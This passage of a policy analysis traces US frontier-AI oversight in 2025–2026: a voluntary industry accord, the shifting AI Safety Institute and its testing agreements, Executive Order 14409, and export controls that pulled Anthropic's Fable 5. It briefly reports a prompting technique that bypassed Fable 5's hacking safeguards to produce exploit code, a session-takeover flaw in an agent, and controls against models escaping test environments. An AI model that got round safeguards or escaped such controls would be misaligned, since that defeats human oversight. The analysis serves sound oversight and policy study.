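These incidents led to a new set of pledges. On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and posted a two-page document on his social network, Truth Social. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives the title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

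Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
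2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

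The accord creates no legal duties, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names no auditors, so presumably each company will choose and pay its own. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who would sit on it.

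Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, which, unlike the pledge, courts can enforce. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. As Duball noted, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act if a company misled its customers about keeping the pledge.

The accord still has some moral force. Six very prominent people signed the short text in public, next to the president, and a company that ignored it would look bad if anyone found out. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward a self-regulatory standard but cautions that it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only measures such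 as legal liability and regulation would reduce the risks. Pascal's argument is stronger on reliability, because concern for its reputation restrains a company only when outsiders can see what it is doing, and the accord gives them very little information about that.

### How the 2026 text compares with the 2023 one

| 2023 commitment | Counterpart in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external testing | Partly returns, as internal monitoring and an external check on controls |
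| 2. Sharing information with companies and governments | Partly returns, as regular meetings between companies |
| 3. Protecting model weights | None in the four points |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | None |
| 5. Watermarks and similar tools | None |
| 6. Public reports on models | None; reports go to a board committee |
| 7. Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | None |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | None in the four points |

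The parts that came back have also changed. In 2023 outside experts were supposed to help test the model, but in 2026 an outsider's job is to assess whether the company's controls work, which is closer to financial auditing. An auditor could find that a company follows its procedures perfectly without learning how well the model can design a pathogen, although a demanding evaluator would probably want to test that too.

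The accord is stronger than the 2023 text in two ways. It applies during training, so it covers models that the public has never used, including those that escape from a test environment. It also gives particular people inside the company a duty to find problems and get them fixed. The 2023 text had no equivalent of the board committee. Outsiders should be able to check whether a listed company has one, because companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already tell their shareholders which board committees they have.

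The biggest loss is public reporting. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance, for example through a transparency report after six months. The accord is somewhat more precise and better fitted to its signatories than its predecessor, but it makes compliance harder for the public to verify. A foreign government could have read the reports that companies promised in 2023, but it has no right to see what an auditor tells Meta's board. Companies may well keep publishing model reports out of habit, or because California requires it, but the accord doesn't oblige them to.

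The list of signatories is also much shorter. Only five of the 16 earlier companies signed again, and xAI is the only newcomer. Amazon and Microsoft, both in the first wave in 2023, are missing. Microsoft did, however, sign another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, a set of 10 principles for responsible AI that came out of a meeting with King Charles III, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* in December 2026.

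In 2023 the companies expected regulation to replace their promises eventually. The 2026 signatories accepted only that it may someday make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also signed the accord as president, and his term ends in January 2029. Unless Congress acts first, his successor will inherit it much as Trump inherited Biden's pledges, with no duty to ask the companies whether they are keeping it.

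## What became of the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements?

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the administration that created it, and five companies now have agreements to let it test their models, up from two. Since January 2025 it has also been renamed twice, been given a narrower purpose and had a series of leaders who each served only briefly. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

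### An office without a law of its own

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Executive Order 14110 had only given NIST a list of testing and guidance work and never mentioned an institute, though people often credit the order with creating it. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to do that work. Congress has considered writing the institute into law but has not done so.

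NIST itself rests on statutes. Its founding law dates from 1901, and a 2020 law directed it to develop ways of measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. The commerce secretary could therefore open a new office there, or close it, without asking Congress.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the institute lost the instructions it worked from but kept its staff, its budget and NIST's general powers. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation did not undo the institute's creation. Unlike the reporting duty, the institute's work relied on companies' consent, so it could continue without a presidential order.

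### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in August 2024

The two memoranda, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024, gave the institute access to models before and after release. Access before release matters most for safety, because the company can still fix a problem or delay the launch. Access afterwards lets testers examine the product people use, and retest it when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

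FedScoop noted that the memoranda went further than the 2023 voluntary commitments because they allowed the government to review the models themselves. Like those commitments, the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda, so a good deal about them is unknown:

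- how long before release the testers get a model;
- whether the company has to offer every major model or can choose;
- whether the institute needs the company's permission to publish results;
- how either side can end the agreement, and with how much notice.

The 2023 pledges were vague, but anyone could read them and argue about whether a company had broken them. An outsider would not know what counted as a breach of the memoranda.

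The American and British institutes made some of their results public. In November and December 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The reports described the tests and gave scores for abilities such as hacking and biological research. The American institute does not appear to have published anything comparable on an American model since.

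### The cuts that nearly closed it

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. The institute did not attend the February AI summit in Paris.

On 19 February, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. The cuts would have spared most of NIST's staff but not the institute's, most of whom were still on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer wrote that the institute was "effectively done for".

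The institute survived. By May, it had narrowly dodged major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. It had come close to disappearing without anyone deciding to abolish it. Had that happened, the two memoranda would still have been valid, but almost nobody would have been left to do the testing.

### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

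The name that Axios reported in May was never used. An early draft of the press release kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025, and the new name, CAISI, did not include the word.

Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The charge was odd because the office had no power to regulate or censor anyone. A week earlier he had sounded much more like his predecessors when he told an awards ceremony that companies want somewhere to go to find out whether a model is safe, and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

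The institute stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers that month, and kept its work on voluntary agreements, model testing and guidelines, but its list of tasks changed. Its testing was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The new list left out watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic content, which Kelly had also wanted the institute to work on.

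The list also gave the institute the jobs of assessing foreign AI systems, including whether adversaries had hidden backdoors in them, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second job complicates any use of the institute to reassure other countries, because a foreign regulator who asks it whether an American model is safe is now asking an office whose duties include arguing against that regulator's rules.

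In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description was fair with respect to the testing itself, but less accurate about whom the testing was for.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, added more tasks, including working with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks such as hackers. Another was to research Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they followed Communist Party talking points and censorship, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China.

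The best evidence that testing had continued came that September. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes joint work with both companies and the British institute to find security flaws in advanced systems. It says the American institute had been helping developers do this "for the last year", so the work began before Trump's inauguration. The companies published their own accounts of the resulting fixes. The testers had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer session that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within a business day.

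### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements, which the parties had renegotiated, were "ongoing", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The new agreements, like the originals, do not appear to be public, so the announcements are the best guide to what changed. NIST wrote mainly about safety risks and how to reduce them in 2024, but in 2026 it emphasized national security and understanding where the United States stood in international AI competition. The new agreements supported testing in classified environments, and their drafters kept them flexible to allow quick responses to new developments. This flexibility is sensible when models change every few months, but it also makes the terms easier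 to alter.

According to the 2026 announcement, developers often hand over versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. With its usual safeguards, a model might refuse to help design a weapon, and testers would learn little about what it knows. That matters because someone who steals the model or tricks it into complying would get around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing through a task force that the institute convenes on the national security risks of AI. The task force also dates from Biden's last months in office.

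NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. If the count starts in August 2024, the institute averaged about two a month. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, which companies' models they covered, or whether any led a company to change or delay a product. The total is therefore good evidence that the institute was active, but weaker evidence that it examined each important model in time.

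Microsoft signed agreements with the American center and the British institute at the same time. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it explains that it signed because testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only these institutes and the agencies they work with have. With the American center, it planned to develop shared datasets and methods for probing how models misbehave or fail.

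The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link led to an error message on 11 May and later redirected to the institute's website. The department did not explain why. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves were affected, but a foreign official who saw the error message might reasonably have thought they were.

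### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the institute, and pushed him out after four days. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing where he had worked. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

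Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced him out too. The Commerce Department called his departure a resignation, and one of its officials said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, became acting head.

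The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News.

The technical staff seem to have been more stable than the leadership. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the Biden administration made head of AI safety in 2024, still held that post in July 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer. Transformer also cited two people familiar with the institute who said it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

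### What the institute stopped publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal revealed the instruction, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes its report. The institute was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

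There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers as well as defenders, and the administration was worried about that kind of misuse. But a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish that a test took place, what kinds of risk it covered and broadly how the model performed, as the reports from late 2024 did.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within weeks, arguing that open findings help American researchers and that the institute's public reports had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He asked for publication to continue "to the extent possible".

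The pause did not cover everything. On 17 July the institute published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities as equal to those of an OpenAI model released six months before it. Six days later NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

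The Kimi K3 report shows what these evaluations involve. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result would be running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

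This report includes American models only for comparison, and the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Readers can infer that the best American models are very good at hacking, but not how well the products on sale prevent customers from using that ability. It is unclear whether officials had exempted Chinese models from the pause or had relaxed it by then.

Even on Chinese models, the institute published less than the Action Plan had asked for. In August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick about reports that the institute's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The plan's words "as appropriate" presumably allowed this, but the administration was still dropping part of a task it had set a year earlier.

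The institute still issues guidance, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST has listed a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, with comments open until February 2027, and another document on preparing for incidents during training and testing. These documents explain how to test a model but give no results for any particular American model.

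### A second new name, and a new boss

The institute took its current name, CAISSI, in the fall of 2026, after the "super intelligence" order described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its job seems unchanged, since the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

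The institute's reporting line changed more. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the institute jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. That would explain why Budd addressed his June letter to them and only copied in Lutnick. By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

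In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the institute is still part of NIST, and NIST's director is its acting head. An informal arrangement needs no order or published reorganization plan, so foreign governments would probably learn of it only from the press.

Critics quoted in the AP report fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the institute more money and attention. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline in June, but had little influence on the decision.

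The institute was never legally independent, since it always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president could fire. It did have some distance from the White House and NIST's reputation for neutral measurement. The move may make government officials more likely to listen to it, but outsiders will have more reason to wonder who approved its next favorable report on an American company.

### How each stage scores

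| Period | Formal survival | Working continuity | Outside visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to January 2025 | Yes: two memoranda in force | Yes: tests before release | Good: joint reports on two American models |
| January to May 2025 | Yes | Probably, under threat of staff cuts | Poor |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | Yes, under a new name and mandate | Yes: security work with both companies | Fair: company accounts and reports on Chinese models |
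| May 2026 | Yes, but with renegotiated terms | Yes: five companies, more than 40 evaluations | Fair: an announcement, part of which the government took down |
| June to September 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to unnamed insiders | Poor for American models, fair for Chinese ones |
| October and November 2026 | Yes, as far as anyone outside can tell | Probably | Poor |

The "yes" for formal survival in May 2026 is generous, because someone who had relied on the 2024 memoranda would have found that the same companies still had agreements with the same office, but on different, unpublished terms.

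### Did the institute survive?

There is a strong case that the institute survived. The incoming president revoked the order behind it on his first day, and a month later it was close to losing most of its staff. Fifteen months after that, it was testing unreleased models and signing up new companies. One of them was xAI, although Elon Musk's AI businesses had stayed away when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help the institute in early 2024. The companies it was testing did not seem to want it gone, and OpenAI publicly called for the government to strengthen it in June 2026.

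The case against durability is that the administration changed nearly everything else about the institute, and no law prevented it. Officials rewrote its mandate, removed a director because of where he had worked, stopped its reports on American models and moved its leadership toward the White House, all under one president. Agreements with five companies also require less than they might seem to, because no one in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what the testers find.

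The American institute's funding and results also count against the more hopeful view. Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. By either estimate, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year testing models that come mostly from American companies.

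The difference shows up in the companies' published safety reports. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The Americans may have found flaws that the companies did not credit to them or could not discuss, especially if the work was classified. The testing probably did survive, but outsiders have to take it mostly on trust. A foreign government that wants to know how an American model performed would currently do better to ask the British government.

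## How far did the terms change without a change of president?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Ten days later his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forced two models off the market, then let them back after less than three weeks. By August the White House had finished a process for reviewing new models and declined to publish it. The same president and commerce secretary were in office throughout.

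### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The terms changed before Trump signed an order. He had planned to sign a broader one on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and others in the technology industry. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. The signed version cut this to 30, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

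Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers new models and puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The Commerce Department, whose institute had testing agreements with developers, only has to be consulted. The agencies had 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

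They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

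Read literally, the 30-day period ends when the first outside partners get the model. People usually describe it as ending later, at public release. The order sets no minimum length for the review, sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, and doesn't require anyone to approve the model at the end.

Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only what officials can base on section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that a law gives to an agency, and under it nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. Both of these section 5 provisions are standard in executive orders. Here they meant that the Commerce Department kept its export-control powers, and that a company could not use the section 3 clause to stop the department from using them.

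### The sequence

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Direction | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Tighter | Private letter |
| 26 June | Anthropic may give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations | Looser | Private letter |
| 26 June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it has shared with the government | Tighter | Request from White House offices |
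| 30 June | The license requirement ends for both Anthropic models | Looser | Private letter |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely | Looser | No published decision |
| 1 August | Officials complete the review framework | Unclear | Unpublished text |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

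According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

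Over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### How an export control reached a product on public sale

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had collected developers' reports under Biden, can do this by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, with no public proposal or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the bureau had used such letters fairly regularly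 to restrict chip exports to China, but never with anything like the breadth of the Anthropic directive.

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that someone might divert to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

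An export control could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. An engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague there has, in law, exported them to China. The letter treated access to a model the same way, so a Canadian student's use of Fable 5 in Ohio could now count as an export. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it had to cut off Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model offline for Americans as well.

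The law probably does not stretch this far. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection, which is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release. The second legal ground also fits badly, because it concerns a particular group of countries, while the letter covered the citizens of every country, including allies.

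The government can argue that some of a model's answers about cyberattacks count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. For this reason Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Commerce could also argue that access lets foreigners extract the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. But Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered such access.

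In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped Biden's chip export rule, which included controls on model weights. That rule would have given it a more regular route thirteen months later, when it had to fit its case to rules written for other purposes.

No court ruled on the letter while it was in force, as far as the public record shows. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. In a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. If Kessler is right, one department can take a leading American model off the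 market without the formal agreement of any other.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI, without imposing a license requirement, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

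OpenAI opened the model to a small group on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. The Commerce Department's institute ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a wide release, and OpenAI released the model widely two days later.

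Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quotes a White House official who objected to that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary, but its explanation suggests that it did not feel entirely free to launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it accepted a limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

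### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. The little that is known about its contents comes mostly from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to reporters. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. By that account, the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either term;
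- excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download;
- limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires secure storage and detailed access logs;
- spreads the review among officials from several parts of the administration.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. This lets testers examine something like what the public will get, but leaves the company less time to fix whatever they find.

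Keeping the framework secret is hard to justify on security grounds alone. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks but not the framework. The Next Web reported that an official defending the decision told reporters that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but other developers may not have seen it. Semafor reported worries in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

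Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants information about the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, and that it asked for a preliminary injunction to get the records sooner. Even if the group won completely, the court would only order the government to hand over records and would not decide whether the framework is lawful.

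The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### Is this licensing?

Many critics with differing politics call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI before becoming a critic, sees an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

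"De facto" is too weak for Anthropic, which needed an actual license for 18 days under a regulation backed by legal penalties. The label fits OpenAI less neatly, since no law required it to wait. Its decision came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor, which must have made the request harder to refuse. But an Axios source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear may not have been the main reason. Either way, OpenAI postponed a planned open launch when the government asked and went ahead once officials were satisfied, which for customers had the same effect as a license.

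It is much less clear whether the arrangements improvised in June have become a permanent system. The framework might set firm limits on what officials can ask for, or it might set none.

The June order never promised that Commerce would leave its other powers unused, so the Center for American Progress goes too far in calling the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order. A company that took the word "voluntary" as a guide to how the government would behave was badly misled, but it was relying more on the order's tone than on its text.

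The administration argues that participation is voluntary and that security required action. The claim that participation is voluntary is accurate about the order and, formally, about GPT-5.6. But it is wrong as a description of how the government treats new models, because the official who said that releases are entirely up to the companies was speaking about a week after the controls on Anthropic ended.

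The security argument deserves more weight. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model. If someone found a general way around Fable 5's safeguards, criminals and hostile states would have had that ability too. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

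The evidence about this particular bypass, however, points the other way. Anthropic reran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and says all eight could produce it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published no technical evidence against it, and the company says the institute's researchers agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extraordinarily strong.

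Officials also gave several reasons for the ban, and each implied a different way to end it. Lutnick warned in his letter of diversion to foreign military intelligence, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sacks blamed a bypass that had not been fixed. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic could fix the bypass but could do little about federal computer security.

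Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department led some observers to suspect that the government had singled the company out. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 makes that less likely. Still, Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. The reason may be that Anthropic's model was already on sale and the company had reportedly refused to withdraw it, but outsiders cannot tell without published criteria.

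Others accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model and want Congress to say how. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic responded to the letter in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), repeating that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of such models under civilian leadership.

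Before launch, Anthropic worked for weeks with the US government and the British institute to test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to teiss. Neither the testing nor the reported approval protected the model when Amazon complained, because nothing obliged officials to give their own testing any weight.

Writing the power into law would not be enough by itself, though, because Lutnick was already acting under a statute. That statute gives the secretary a lot of discretion and was written with other technologies in mind. A law could limit that discretion only if it set out what makes a model too dangerous, who decides, and how quickly the company can appeal.

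### Tightening as fast as loosening

Without a statute, the executive branch can impose restrictions on AI developers as quickly as a new president can remove a predecessor's safeguards. Trump revoked the reporting duty he inherited, and in 2026 Lutnick's signature took Fable 5 offline within hours. In both cases the government needed no vote and no public explanation, and the companies had no period in which to object.

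Courts and Congress were too slow to matter in June. Market pressure probably mattered more, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein pointed out at the time. Such pressure may shorten a restriction, but it isn't set out in any document that someone could check in advance.

Lifting the controls did not restore the old terms either. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses of those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right in the letter ending the controls to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm notes that the exact terms of those commitments are undisclosed.

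These promises therefore differ from the pledges of 2023, which carried no penalty of their own, and Anthropic now has a strong reason to keep its word. The government took on no matching obligation, and the phrase "should circumstances change" lets it act even if Anthropic does everything it promised. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked."

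A company planning a launch has to guess how long that trust will last. Foreign governments have even less information, particularly since officials told the institute in June to stop publishing its reports on models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile". A foreign official who read the order on 2 June could have expected light oversight, which would have proved wrong within ten days. By 12 June the same official could have concluded that Washington would keep its strongest models at home, and that would have proved wrong by the end of the month.

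## Why did some arrangements last and others not?

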